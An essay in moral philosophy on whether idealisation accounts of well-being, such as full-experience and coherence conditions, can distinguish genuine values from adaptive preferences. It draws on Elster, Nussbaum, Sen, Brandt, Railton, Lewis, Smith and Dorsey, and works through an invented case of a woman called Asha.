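# Genuine values and adaptive preferences: can idealisation tell them apart?

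## Wants shaped by what is available

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds at least partly because she lacks alternatives or believes she does. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983; new edition 2016), which takes the fable of the fox and the grapes as its model. In La Fontaine's version, a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis. He would gladly eat them but can't reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

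If a utilitarian measures welfare by how far people get what they want, shutting the fox out of the vineyard does not reduce his welfare, since he thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never get any, so his opinion is a poor justification for shutting him out. In a companion essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, Elster makes this objection to every variety of utilitarianism, whether it assesses acts or rules, averages or totals. The preface to the 2016 edition describes the limiting case, in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Any treatment would then satisfy them, and "satisfy people's preferences" would give no guidance.

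The problem extends well beyond utilitarianism to any view on which a person's good depends on what she wants or values. Any such view needs some account of the wants that deprivation produces. Many philosophers respond with idealisation, which means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those she would have under specified better conditions, or testing her actual attitudes against them. For example, the conditions might be that she knows at first hand what the alternatives are like and that her attitudes fit together. Others doubt that idealisation can distinguish the preferences that deserve authority from the merely adapted ones, and some doubt that adaptation is a defect at all.

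Human cases are harder to interpret than the fox's. Martha Nussbaum describes one in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma lived in a squatters' colony in Trivandrum, in the south Indian state of Kerala, and worked at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children from hers and did all the housework. By Nussbaum's account, none of this struck Jayamma as wrong. She took it for the way things were and would be, and wasted no energy wishing for anything else.

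General timidity doesn't explain why she put up with the wage. The book's introduction, *Feminism and International Development*, mentions her fierce quarrels with her children and neighbours, and Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity.

Still, Jayamma may have kept silent about her wage because she shrewdly judged that she would lose her job if she complained. Nussbaum herself remarks that women often say one thing in the presence of oppression and another to those they trust. She did speak with Jayamma, through a translator, Leela Gulati, who had studied Jayamma's life years before, so the reading rests on more than silence. But even if the acquiescence was fully sincere, it is a slightly odd example of a *preference*, because nobody reports that Jayamma ranked low pay above high pay. She seems instead to have lacked the thought that the kiln was wronging her.

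### Preferences, values and a person's good

Strictly, a preference ranks one thing above another. A desire can have a single object, and someone can desire two things without having decided which she wants more. To value something is, roughly, to think it worth wanting or admiring, which a person can do without wanting it at the time. The literature loosely calls all of these "preferences", which does little harm as long as readers remember that preferences, desires and values can conflict. Nussbaum stresses that people also have preferences about their preferences, and commitments they keep because they distrust what they will want later.

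Economists have sometimes used "preference" in a much thinner sense. On the approach that Nussbaum traces to Paul Samuelson, a preference is just what a person's choices reveal. Jayamma turned up at the kiln and took the wage, so she preferred that to the alternatives, and there is no further fact about whether she had come to accept it. Nussbaum objects that actions need interpreting. Before anyone can ask whether two choices are consistent, they must say what the person was aiming at, and that requires looking at more than the choices. The debate about adaptation needs the richer notion, on which preferences are psychological states that combine with beliefs to explain what people do.

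Even with the richer notion, whether a preference counts as distorted can depend on how generally it is described. The economist Gary Becker observed in his 1992 Nobel address that women and members of minorities often invest too little in their own education because they grew up believing that they couldn't do what others do. Nussbaum points out that such a woman's general preference for a flourishing life may be undamaged, while her concrete preference for little schooling, which she sees as the best available route to that life, rests on a false belief.

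Subjectivism about a person's good holds that things are good for her because she has the right kind of favourable attitude to them, while objectivism holds that some things are good for her whatever her attitudes to them. An objectivist can agree that people tend to want what is good for them, but she denies that wanting it makes it good. A subjectivist need not count every passing whim, since she can restrict which attitudes are of the right kind. A preference or value with the authority to settle what is good for its holder is a *genuine value*, and much of the disagreement is over what confers that authority.

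The best-known reason for giving attitudes this authority is the thought that a person's good must suit her and not be alien to her. This is the fit requirement, which philosophers often call the resonance constraint. Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) gives the standard defence. If opera leaves someone cold, and would go on leaving her cold however much she heard and understood, it is hard to see what makes it good *for her*, even if opera is a splendid thing. Railton objects that a conception of her good that included opera would be alienated, because it would assign her a benefit in which she could find nothing to care about.

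Adaptation challenges this thought, because a life may fit a person only because deprivation has changed her to suit it, and not because the life has changed to suit her. Jayamma's low expectations suited her by the time Nussbaum met her. If a demand for equal pay seemed foreign to her, that may be only because of her years at the kiln. Railton has an answer of sorts, since his version asks what a person would find attractive *if* she were rational and aware, not what she happens to find attractive today. This kind of fit already requires some idealisation, but it also limits how far the idealisation can go, because the improved person's reactions must still bear on the good of the actual one.

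### What makes a preference adaptive

Philosophers who would all call Jayamma's attitude adaptive mean different things by the word. Elster uses it narrowly, for cases where someone, like the fox, first wants a thing, then finds it out of reach, and then stops wanting it. The change is unconscious, as Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, and it relieves cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of wanting what one can't have.

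Jayamma may not qualify by that test. Nussbaum gives no indication that she once wanted equal pay and talked herself out of it. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma better fits the account of the economist Amartya Sen, which includes people with a lifelong habit of doing without. One of Sen's examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6 per cent of widowers ranked their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care.

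The startling gap is in how people rated their health. A woman with a low standard for being well does not necessarily prefer to be ill. So the survey is good evidence that people's expectations can fall to match their circumstances, but weaker evidence that their wants fall too.

Sen's cases all concern something important, such as nutrition or health, and so do most of Nussbaum's, but Nussbaum doesn't quite settle whether the missing thing must be important for a preference to count as adaptive. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) complains that Nussbaum relies on the concept without giving a clear account of it. Terlazzo later proposed asking whether the person's options were acceptable, so that nobody need condemn what the person came to prefer. Elizabeth Barnes, who asks whether others may discount disabled people's reports that they are content,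 considers the charge that someone has settled for a worse condition because her options were restricted. Donald Bruckner defines an adaptive preference as one that has come into line with a person's options, whether or not the person has settled for something worse, and he thinks many such preferences are perfectly rational.

If "adaptive" means "settling for less than one should", then adaptive preferences are suspect by definition, and we can't ask whether adapting is bad. It seems better to keep only what these writers' definitions share, which is that an adaptive preference is explained at least in part by the person's real or perceived lack of alternatives.

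"Explained" here means causally explained. A woman who would have loved running a household in any society, but lives in one that offers her nothing else, has a preference that matches her options without being adaptive. A rough test is whether she would still have the preference if the alternatives had been open, though this can mislead when two causes were each sufficient. The definition says "perceived" because the fox would have done the same if there had been a ladder behind the trellis where he couldn't see it.

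This core is deliberately wide and includes changes that hardly anyone regrets. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Short boys want to be basketball stars. Most such people adjust their wants to what they find they can do, without deliberate effort, and she thinks this is often a good thing. She objects that Elster's definition can't distinguish them from the serf who never aspires to political equality. She argues that making this distinction requires a view about which goods people have a right to.

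### What adaptation is not

Wants can also change in other ways, some of which look like adaptation to an observer. The clearest is learning, as when a girl plays the violin for a year, finds that she dislikes it, and so discovers something about violins and about herself. Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by reversibility. Someone who prefers the city when she lives there and the country when she lives there will switch back as soon as she moves, whereas a preference based on experience tends to last. This test is useful for such quick adjustments but less so for lifelong habits, which can be hard to change even when they don't rest on any discovery.

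Elster uses *character planning* to mean reshaping one's own desires knowingly and deliberately, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. In an epigraph to Elster's chapter, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that the fox's dismissal of the grapes would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through his desire, and not by deceiving himself about the fruit. The fox may end up in the same state either way, at peace without the grapes.

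Kolm's remark also shows that the fable, read literally, is an awkward example, because the fox's tastes haven't changed. He still likes sweet grapes but now falsely believes that these ones are sour. This is close to what Elster classes as wishful thinking, where the perception of the situation changes but the desire doesn't. Tasting the grapes would correct this fox, but it would do much less for one who had truly gone off grapes. Nussbaum doubts that changes in belief and changes in desire can be separated so cleanly in people, because a human desire usually includes a view of what is good about its object. If she is right, many real cases will involve both.

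Elster also excludes desires that someone else has deliberately induced. That exclusion is hard to maintain in the political cases. As Nussbaum recounts, John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted willing obedience from women and used the whole force of education to produce it. A girl brought up that way has few alternatives, and her desires have also been deliberately shaped. It may be impossible to tell which of these explains her submissiveness. Under the wide definition, her preference counts as adaptive as long as the lack of alternatives partly explains it.

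Finally, a person can give up a goal and go on wanting it. Nussbaum's other main example, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought abuse was part of a woman's lot and had no sense that she had a right against it. But she believed all along that her situation was bad, and she wanted the violence to stop. Nussbaum calls her adaptation the shallowest among the women she describes. Vasanti had adjusted her plans and her sense of what she could claim, but one could go further than Nussbaum and say that her desire for the violence to stop hadn't adapted at all. An observer who watched only her conduct would have classed her with Jayamma, which is another reason not to infer preferences directly from choices.

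### Whose preference, whose good, whose decision

Discussions of adaptation tend to conflate three questions: whether a preference is truly the person's own, whether satisfying it would be good for her, and whether other people, or the state, should defer to it.

Whether a want is a person's own, whether satisfying it is good for them, and whether others should defer to it are questions that can have different answers. If a hypnotist gives a man a taste for daily exercise, satisfying it may do him a great deal of good, though the taste arguably isn't his own. A climber can examine her love of dangerous routes from every side, endorse it wholeheartedly, and still be worse off for having it. Most people think that a competent adult may refuse a treatment that would plainly benefit her, and that her doctors must respect the refusal even if they are certain it is bad for her. The economist John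 Harsanyi wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation of social utility. He could do this and still accept that a sadist's wants are his own and that the sadist would enjoy satisfying them.

These distinctions affect what the classic texts can establish. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion "of justice and social choice". Nussbaum asks when preferences are a good guide to the basic political principles that belong in a constitution. Both questions are about deference at the level of a whole society. A constitution might rightly guarantee equal pay however content Jayamma was without it, but that would leave open whether equal pay was better *for her* and, if so, what made it better. And even if her contentment was a poor guide to her good, it wouldn't follow that anyone was entitled to overrule her.

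### Two versions of Asha

An invented case lets us hold a person's history fixed and vary the rest. Asha grew up in a place where girls leave school at twelve, and she left at that age. Now an adult with a daughter, she says sincerely, and under no pressure, that she prefers household work to study. If girls there had stayed in school, she would very probably have come to prefer something else, so her preference is adaptive in the wide sense.

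In version one, Asha also admires learning. She speaks with respect of the schoolteacher and the nurse, and she wants her daughter to stay at school well past twelve. These views do not strictly contradict her stated preference for herself, since a life that suits a girl of ten need not suit her mother, but they are in tension with it. A friend who wanted to question the preference could begin from things Asha already believes.

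In version two, the friend would have nowhere to start. Asha values a well-run house, her neighbours' good opinion and being needed by her family. She thinks studying is dull and for people with nothing better to do, and she wants her daughter to have exactly the life she has had. She isn't suppressing any doubts. Everything she cares about fits the life she leads, partly because no other life was ever available to her.

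## What a person would want after full experience

Someone who has known only one way of life is badly placed to compare it with others. The full-experience condition therefore requires the idealised person to know what each alternative is like, at first hand or by equally vivid means, and gives authority to what she would then prefer. It appeals to subjectivists because it offers a reply to the fox who calls the grapes sour, and the reply doesn't depend on anyone else's judgement of what is good for him.

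John Stuart Mill gave the best-known early version of this test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, he consults people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of these competent judges decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that pleasure is the more valuable. Mill gives little weight to a fool's contentment with his life, because the fool has experienced no other kind.

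Mill also considers people who enjoyed poetry or ideas when they were young and later gave them up for cruder pleasures. They have tried both, so they seem to be qualified judges who prefer the lower pleasures. Mill compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant, and replies that people easily lose it when their work and company give them no chance to use it. He thinks these people never deliberately chose the lower pleasures, but took them up because they could get no others or could no longer enjoy any others. Mill was very nearly describing adaptive preferences, over a century before Elster did.

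Mill's test compares pleasures using the preferences of a group. Later philosophers apply the same idea to whole options and to one person at a time. On the version in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009), if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. The move from the group to the individual matters for the fit requirement, since a unanimous preference among opera lovers wouldn't make opera good for a man who doesn't enjoy it.

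Henry Sidgwick had already worked out a version for the individual in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He observed that people badly want some things that then disappoint them, so a thing's goodness can't consist in somebody's actually desiring it. He proposed considering instead what a person would desire if she judged it attainable and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. Both conditions help with the fox, who makes the reverse mistake of disparaging grapes he would have enjoyed. If he judged the grapes attainable, he would have no motive to disparage them, and he would know from the forecast how they taste.

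Sidgwick was not quite satisfied with this, because he thought that calling something good for a person also implies that she rationally ought to pursue it, and a forecast of her desires leaves that out. Many later philosophers have been happy to leave it out. Sobel lists Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi, John Rawls, Richard Hare, Peter Railton and James Griffin among those who endorsed or elaborated accounts of this kind.

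### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt turned the idea into something like a course of treatment. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he drew on the psychology of learning, which holds that people acquire many of their desires by association. A thing becomes attractive or repellent because it has accompanied something pleasant or unpleasant. These associations can also fade, which psychologists call extinction. For example, a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Brandt wanted to know which human desires would fade in a similar way if people repeatedly confronted the facts.

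Brandt's procedure, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", goes roughly as follows. The person starts with all the available, relevant information. Velleman (1988) notes that availability and relevance are separate requirements. Information is available, roughly, if the science of the day accepts it or public evidence supports it, and it is relevant if thinking about it would affect what she wants. She then pictures the relevant facts as vividly as she can, at a moment when doing so can affect the desire in question. She does this repeatedly, because a desire built up over years is unlikely to give way to a single reminder.

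Brandt describes the exercise as "value-free reflection" because nobody may use praise, blame, rewards or an appeal to authority to help it along, and the person may not tell herself that the desire is unworthy. The desires that survive count as rational, as do any new ones the process produces, while those that fade count as irrational.

Brandt describes four kinds of mistaken desire that he expects the treatment to weaken. The simplest rest on false beliefs. Others come from generalising from an untypical example, as when a child bitten by one dog grows up avoiding all dogs. A third kind comes from early deprivation. A child who had too little affection or money may become an adult who can never get enough of it, long after the shortage has ended. Finally, a culture can pass on desires and aversions to people who have had no contact with their objects. A girl may learn from her elders'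 jokes and frowns that a studious woman is ridiculous, although she has never met one. Brandt calls such attitudes artificial if experience of the thing itself could not have produced them.

Brandt's category of early deprivation doesn't fit Jayamma, the brick worker in Kerala. He uses it to explain why people want *too much* of what they once lacked, whereas Sen and Nussbaum describe people who expect or claim too little. Their cases fit better under false belief and cultural transmission. Jayamma could have learned to take unequal pay for granted from everyone around her, without anyone arguing for it.

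The treatment may prove too strong, because people learn nearly all their likings, including a fondness for Christmas carols and affection for their mothers. Someone who kept reminding himself that carols merely happened to accompany presents might conceivably stop caring for them, but it would be odd to conclude that he had been irrational to enjoy them. Brandt therefore counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders *would actually* diminish it. Adrian Piper objects, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that this is no restriction, since what the reminders would do is just as hypothetical as what they conceivably could do.

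This objection seems too quick. Saying that a glass would break if I dropped it is different from saying that it might conceivably bounce, even if I never drop it. Admittedly, claims about which desires would survive Brandt's treatment are mostly guesses. His restriction also creates a problem, because a desire too deeply rooted for any reminder to shift will pass the test, and Anita Superson has argued that the desires of oppressed people may be like that.

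### Asking the informed self for advice

On the view described so far, the desires that have authority are those of the person who has been through the process. But what she wants for herself may not help someone who hasn't. For example, someone who knows everything has no desire to learn more, but learning more could still benefit the rest of us.

Railton deals with this in "Moral Realism", published the same year as "Facts and Values". He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and "complete and vivid knowledge" of himself and his surroundings. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Something is good for A if it would satisfy the kind of interest this advice picks out.

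Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves milk because it is familiar and he thinks it will settle his stomach. His informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is homesick and also dehydrated, a condition travellers often can't detect in themselves. Milk is hard to digest and would make his stomach and the dehydration worse, whereas plenty of clear fluid would soon help. Even knowing how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids, Lonnie-Plus would want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he would much rather have milk.

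On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his bodily constitution, his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the drinks he can get, not because his adviser, Lonnie-Plus, wishes him to have them. The adviser's wish depends on those facts, as a competent doctor's opinion depends on the patient's condition. This doesn't quite fit the usual definition of subjectivism, though Lonnie's capacities for liking and disliking things are among the facts that matter.

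Railton explains why Lonnie should care what this imaginary person wants by appealing to how people deal with doubts about their own desires. If I wonder whether something is really good for me, it is usually because I suspect that I know too little or that a few striking features have carried me away. Learning that I would still want myself to want it if I had full knowledge would ease the worry, and learning the opposite would make it worse. In that second case I might still have the desire, but I would feel that something counted against acting on it.

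Without the adviser, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later, still longing for something familiar, he passes a shop with a 7-Up sign, buys a couple of bottles and gradually cheers up. He has more that night and wakes feeling much better. On later trips he tends to look for 7-Up or something like it when he is ill. Over the years he develops a real desire for clear drinks and an aversion to milk at such times, though he may never understand why. Railton thinks that people's wants often move towards their interests through this kind of trial and error. This makes the informed adviser somewhat less fanciful, because ordinary experience gradually gives people some of the knowledge that she has in full.

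But people can learn by trial and error only from what they get to try. Railton says that people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests, because they never have the experiences that would alert them. A culture can make up for this by handing down what earlier generations learned, but he adds that it can equally well instil wants that conflict with people's interests. Lonnie was arguably lucky that the shop stocked 7-Up. A worker who has never seen a woman earn a man's wage has had no such luck, so her contentment is little evidence of how she would feel about earning one.

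### Why being told is not enough

Railton's adviser has vivid knowledge, and Brandt's patient pictures the facts vividly. Vividness is also central to David Lewis's definition of value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains the main terms. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a reflective addict may crave the drug without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we have full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means we imagine thoroughly what it would be like for it to be realised. "We" may be a large population or, at the limit, only the speaker.

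Lewis defines value in general, but his condition applies easily to one person's good. Sobel reports Lewis's suggestion that this condition matches what people already do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we think we can judge better once we have. We are most willing to let our desires decide in matters of mere taste, such as food, where we usually know very well what the options are like.

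Words often fail to give us this knowledge. Sobel supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it, but at present he has no desire to. He could read about its acidity and sugar content, and learn that most people enjoy it, and still not want to taste it. A friend might tell him that it is sharper than melon and sweeter than orange, but this would help only because he has eaten melons and oranges. The less an alternative resembles anything in a person's life, the less a description can convey, so deprivation makes descriptions less useful to the people who most need them.

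A person can also accept a fact without its changing what she wants. Many smokers can recite the risks of smoking, and someone can believe everything a schoolteacher says about the satisfactions of reading and still have no desire to read. Brandt therefore requires vivid and repeated attention to the facts.

David Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good motive for idealising at all. Sobel replies that the idealised person needs information and experience to understand accurately what each option would be like. If I refuse pineapple because I imagine that it tastes of soap, my refusal reflects how I feel about soap. It has little bearing on whether pineapple would be good for me, even if only my likes and dislikes could settle that question. On this view, experience ensures that a person's attitudes are about the option as it really is, without overruling those attitudes.

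He compares the condition to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that what she tasted earlier doesn't bias the result. They can do all this double-blind, so that nobody knows which flavour is expected to win. Perhaps the full-experience condition's main strength is that its proponents can specify what would make a preference trustworthy without first deciding which preference they hope to find.

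Full experience is a demanding condition. A spoonful is enough to judge an ice cream, but a month of reading lessons doesn't show a beginner what it is like to read well. If she is struggling, reading is slow and embarrassing, and she may well conclude that it's not for her. To have full experience of a life with books, she would have to become good at reading. The same is true of many other goods that deprivation puts out of reach, such as skilled work or a say in public affairs.

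### The fox tastes the grapes

The fox of the fable is an easy case. Once he tastes the grapes and finds them sweet, he no longer thinks badly of them. Every version of the condition gives this result. On Brandt's version, the fox would lose his aversion when he confronted the facts, because it depends on a false belief. Lewis's version requires only that the fox imagine the taste correctly.

If the fox has really gone off grapes, so that he no longer wants even sweet ones, much depends on whether he would still enjoy them. If he would, he is like Sobel with the pineapple. He lacks the desire now, but tasting would produce it, so the grapes are still good for him. If his palate has changed and he finds sweet grapes disgusting, tasting them will confirm his preference. A defender of the condition then has to say that grapes are no longer good for him, however his palate came to change. That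 may be right about fruit, but it is harder to accept about someone whom hardship has left unable to enjoy company or learning, a state Mill attributed to some of his failed judges.

Tasting the grapes could also confirm the fox's opinion. If they are in fact sour, his opinion survives the test and gains whatever authority the test confers, even though he formed it by wishful thinking. The full-experience condition tests only whether a preference would last, not how it began.

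Railton's version adds a complication, because his adviser has to put himself in the position of the actual fox, who can't climb the trellis. Fox-Plus knows that the grapes are delicious, but also that pining for them would only make the fox unhappy, so he might well want the fox *not* to want them. Going without still needn't be as good for the fox as having the grapes. They would be good for him if he got them, even though wanting them is bad for him while he can't. Anyone who uses the adviser to criticise adaptation therefore has to ask him about the grapes themselves, because he may recommend the adaptation if asked only what the fox should want.

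Asha's preference is for a kind of life, so the test takes more than a mouthful. In version one, where she prefers household work but admires learning, she knows the household thoroughly. She knows study only as a child of twelve knows it, along with what she has seen of the teacher and the nurse from outside. Her idealised counterpart would know what it is like to read with ease, to follow a difficult subject for years and to have others rely on what she knows. She would also know what it is like to run a household after choosing it over something else, which the actual Asha has never done. (Whether one mind could hold all these experiences together is a further difficulty.)

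This counterpart would quite likely see more value in study for herself than Asha does. Asha already responds to learning in other people and wants it for her daughter, so it would be a little surprising if she found nothing in it once she had it. The counterpart's advice is less obvious. Asha is an adult with a family, and the advice has to suit her as she is, so the counterpart might advise her to join an evening class rather than become a nurse. The counterpart might also try everything and go back to the household with no regrets. In that case, defenders of the condition would accept Asha's preference as a genuine value, even though she first acquired it because she had no other choice.

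### A more modest standard

All of this requires knowledge that nobody has. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Fumagalli tries to keep the advantages of idealisation with a less demanding standard. He distinguishes a person's actual preferences from the *informed* ones she can form from accurate information and considered judgement, and from the *ideal* ones she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He calls the ideal standard untenable and defends the informed one. Informed preferences must be reasonably accurate about the options and reasonably consistent. To be consistent, for example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should prefer tea to milk. Both requirements come in degrees, and how much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice.

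Fumagalli answers five objections, mostly from economists and philosophers of economics. One, which he calls the objection from inner rational agents, is that economists who correct people's choices assume a perfectly rational chooser inside each of us, for whom there is no psychological evidence. He replies that one can state the conditions a preference must meet without assuming that an inner chooser already has it. Another, the objection from unfeasible preference reconstruction, is that nobody can work out what people's informed preferences would be, because conflicts among their actual preferences can be resolved in several ways. Fumagalli thinks people are rarely that inconsistent. Researchers can often build on the choices that are consistent, and experiments suggest that many people will revise their choices when they notice an inconsistency.

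Some critics object that the concept of preference is ambiguous, because some theorists use it to mean choices and others to mean mental states. Fumagalli replies that different notions may suit different purposes. Other critics want to replace the concept, arguing that preferences derive from deeper desires and that we should build our theories on those. Fumagalli replies that theories based on desires face the same dispute over whether to count actual, informed or ideal ones.

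The objection from dubious normative commitments is the most fundamental. Daniel Hausman argues that even a well-informed preference is at best evidence of what is good for someone, and that her good doesn't consist in satisfying it. Fumagalli replies in part that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off than satisfying confused ones. Hausman could agree, since we would expect this if informed preferences were good evidence. Fumagalli's stronger point is that without some theory of welfare, it is hard to tell when preferences are good evidence.

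He cites adaptation in his article as one reason to distrust actual preferences, but it is not clear that the modest standard does much about it. One approach he defends, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, treats one option as clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Further study was never available to Asha, so her choices can't show how she ranks it. Someone could tell her accurately about a school that takes adults, including its hours, fees and the jobs its pupils go on to. She could understand all of this, rank her options with perfect consistency and still prefer household work, with very little idea of what studying would be like.

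## What coheres with the rest of a person's values

In version one of the example, Asha prefers household work to study but wants her daughter to stay at school. A friend can't give her years of study to compare with her years of housework, but he can point out that she wants for her daughter something she says isn't for her. The coherence condition, which builds on remarks like this, gives a preference authority only if it fits with the person's other preferences, values and beliefs about what is good.

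The condition appeals to subjectivists because the person herself supplies the standard. Everyone has conflicting attitudes, so if a person's good depends on her attitudes, we need a way to decide which of them count. If we go by which attitude the rest of her attitudes support, then whenever we overrule something she wants, we do so for the sake of other things she cares about. We couldn't be sure of this if we went by strength, since her strongest current desire may be a craving she would rather be rid of, or if we relied on an outside judge, who might choose something alien to her.

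Without some coherence among a person's beliefs, it may be unclear what they value. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, describes someone who believes that being a philosopher is good for him, but doesn't believe that the activities that make up a philosopher's life are good for him. The first belief suggests that he values being a philosopher, but his view of the activities suggests that he doesn't. Once he makes his beliefs coherent, he will either believe that both the life and its activities are good for him or stop believing that the life is.

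### Consistency and mutual support

"Coherence" can mean formal consistency or mutual support. Formal consistency requires that a person's preferences form a ranking without circles and that her means suit her ends. For example, a mother who wants her daughter to become a nurse, and knows that nurses need schooling, shouldn't take her out of school at twelve. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, calls philosophers "orthodox Humeans" if they hold that reason requires our desires to be consistent in this way but doesn't require us to want any particular thing for its own sake.

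Formal consistency rules out very little. Suppose Asha compares housework, shop work and study in pairs, with no ties. She can prefer either option in each of the three pairs, which makes eight possible patterns. Only two of these are circular. The other six are consistent, one for each possible ranking of the three options. A woman who has lowered her aspirations in every part of her life can therefore have consistent preferences.

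Mutual support is more demanding than consistency. Imagine a woman who wants to visit her aunt in hospital, write to a friend who has emigrated and teach her nephew to swim. These could be three separate wants that are consistent with each other. But a general concern for the people close to her would explain all three and give her a reason for each. Once she recognises this concern, she may notice that it also applies to a brother she hasn't spoken to for years, and that it now counts against her wish to get even with him.

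*Value Coherence* (2001), a dissertation from the University of Minnesota, extends this idea to the justification of values in general. Most theories treat a few values, such as happiness or autonomy, as foundations and use them to justify everything else. A utilitarian, for example, thinks art is valuable because it makes people happy. The dissertation argues that this approach overlooks how values depend on one another, and that they can justify each other without foundations.

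A person is less clearly at fault if her values don't support one another. Julia Markovits thinks there is something "arbitrary and dogmatic" about valuing many unrelated ends with no deeper explanation of why they matter. Sobel discusses her view using the example of someone who values playing the board game Parcheesi. If this person also likes brass bands and growing leeks, and can't say what connects these interests, she doesn't seem confused to me, and I can't see why finding a connection would improve her life. The case for resolving conflicts among a person's values is much stronger than the case for unifying unrelated ones.

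### Smith's hope of convergence

Michael Smith made mutual support central to an account of what people have reason to do, most famously in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Internal Reasons*, first published in 1995, Smith (2009) holds that whether it is desirable for someone to act in a certain way depends, as a matter of meaning, on whether she would want to act that way if she were fully rational. For Smith, a fully rational person has a maximally informed, coherent and unified set of desires.

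A person approaches this ideal by looking for a more general desire that would explain and justify the specific things she wants. If adding it would make her set of desires more coherent and unified, the new set is rationally preferable to the old one, and she has a reason to change. She may then drop specific desires that no longer fit and acquire others. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service quotes Smith as writing, "Systematic reasoning creates new underived desires and destroys old."

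An underived desire is a desire for something for its own sake. If Asha wanted a nurse's wage, formal consistency could require her to want schooling, but it could never lead her to want learning for its own sake. Smith's procedure could lead her to that desire if the desire made better sense of what she already cares about.

Smith also hoped that fully rational people, whatever desires they started with, would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. He was encouraged that moral argument tends to produce agreement. If fully rational people wouldn't converge, he thought, there would be no reasons of the kind we take ourselves to have when we argue about what to do.

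Many people doubt this, because it seems that two perfectly informed and rational people could want different things. A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, which we can justify without relying on experience, as in mathematics. Smith suggests that the a priori truths are those we would all converge on if our beliefs about them were maximally informed, coherent and unified. According to the post, we have just as much reason to expect coherent desires to converge.

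Comparing desires to beliefs seems to overstate how far desires would converge. If two people disagree about whether a proof is valid, they can't both be right, so each has a reason to keep looking for a mistake. But if one wants a life among horses and the other a life among boats, neither has to be mistaken. Convergence is more plausible for attitudes to cruelty than for preferences like these.

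A theory of what is good for a particular person doesn't need everyone to converge on a single way of life. Smith could also count people's tastes among their circumstances, so that all fully rational people might agree that someone who loves boats should sail. But this makes adaptation harder to deal with. If Asha's liking for housework is one of her circumstances, everyone might agree that a life of housework is best for her, whereas if it is one of the desires under review, it might be rejected. Smith would need a way to decide which it is, and the demand for coherence doesn't obviously provide one.

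Smith has since changed his mind about part of this. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his book wrongly explained how people can criticise desires for things wanted for their own sake, and he now looks for a better explanation in the nature of agency. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) defends two moral principles that people must weigh against each other. This weakens the claim that any rational person must unify her desires, but it has less effect on the narrower claim that we need coherence to work out what a particular person values.

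### Finding out what she already values

Dale Dorsey makes a claim of this narrower kind. His theory starts from the fit requirement, which he thinks a person's desires can't satisfy. Kelley reports Dorsey's example of a recovering addict who wants a drug but doesn't value taking it. If the drug were good for the addict because he wanted it, his good would conflict with what he cares about. So Dorsey ties a person's good to her values.

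David Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, while Dorsey holds that it is to believe that the thing is good for oneself. Dorsey's account covers only the kind of valuing that bears on the person's own good. He values a stranger's broken leg healing, for example, but not in the way he values being a philosopher.

Two of Dorsey's papers explain why these beliefs need some idealisation. "Subjectivism without Desire" (2012) introduces the coherence condition to deal with cases like the man who thinks well of being a philosopher but not of what philosophers do. "Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism" (2017) adds a condition of full consideration to deal with people who would like to be philosophers because they expect fame and fortune, and who would stop thinking it good for them if they knew what it was really like. Kelley combines the two conditions, stating Dorsey's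 view as the claim that something is good for a person if and only if she would believe it good for her if her beliefs about her good were coherent and she had fully considered the relevant ways the thing might be.

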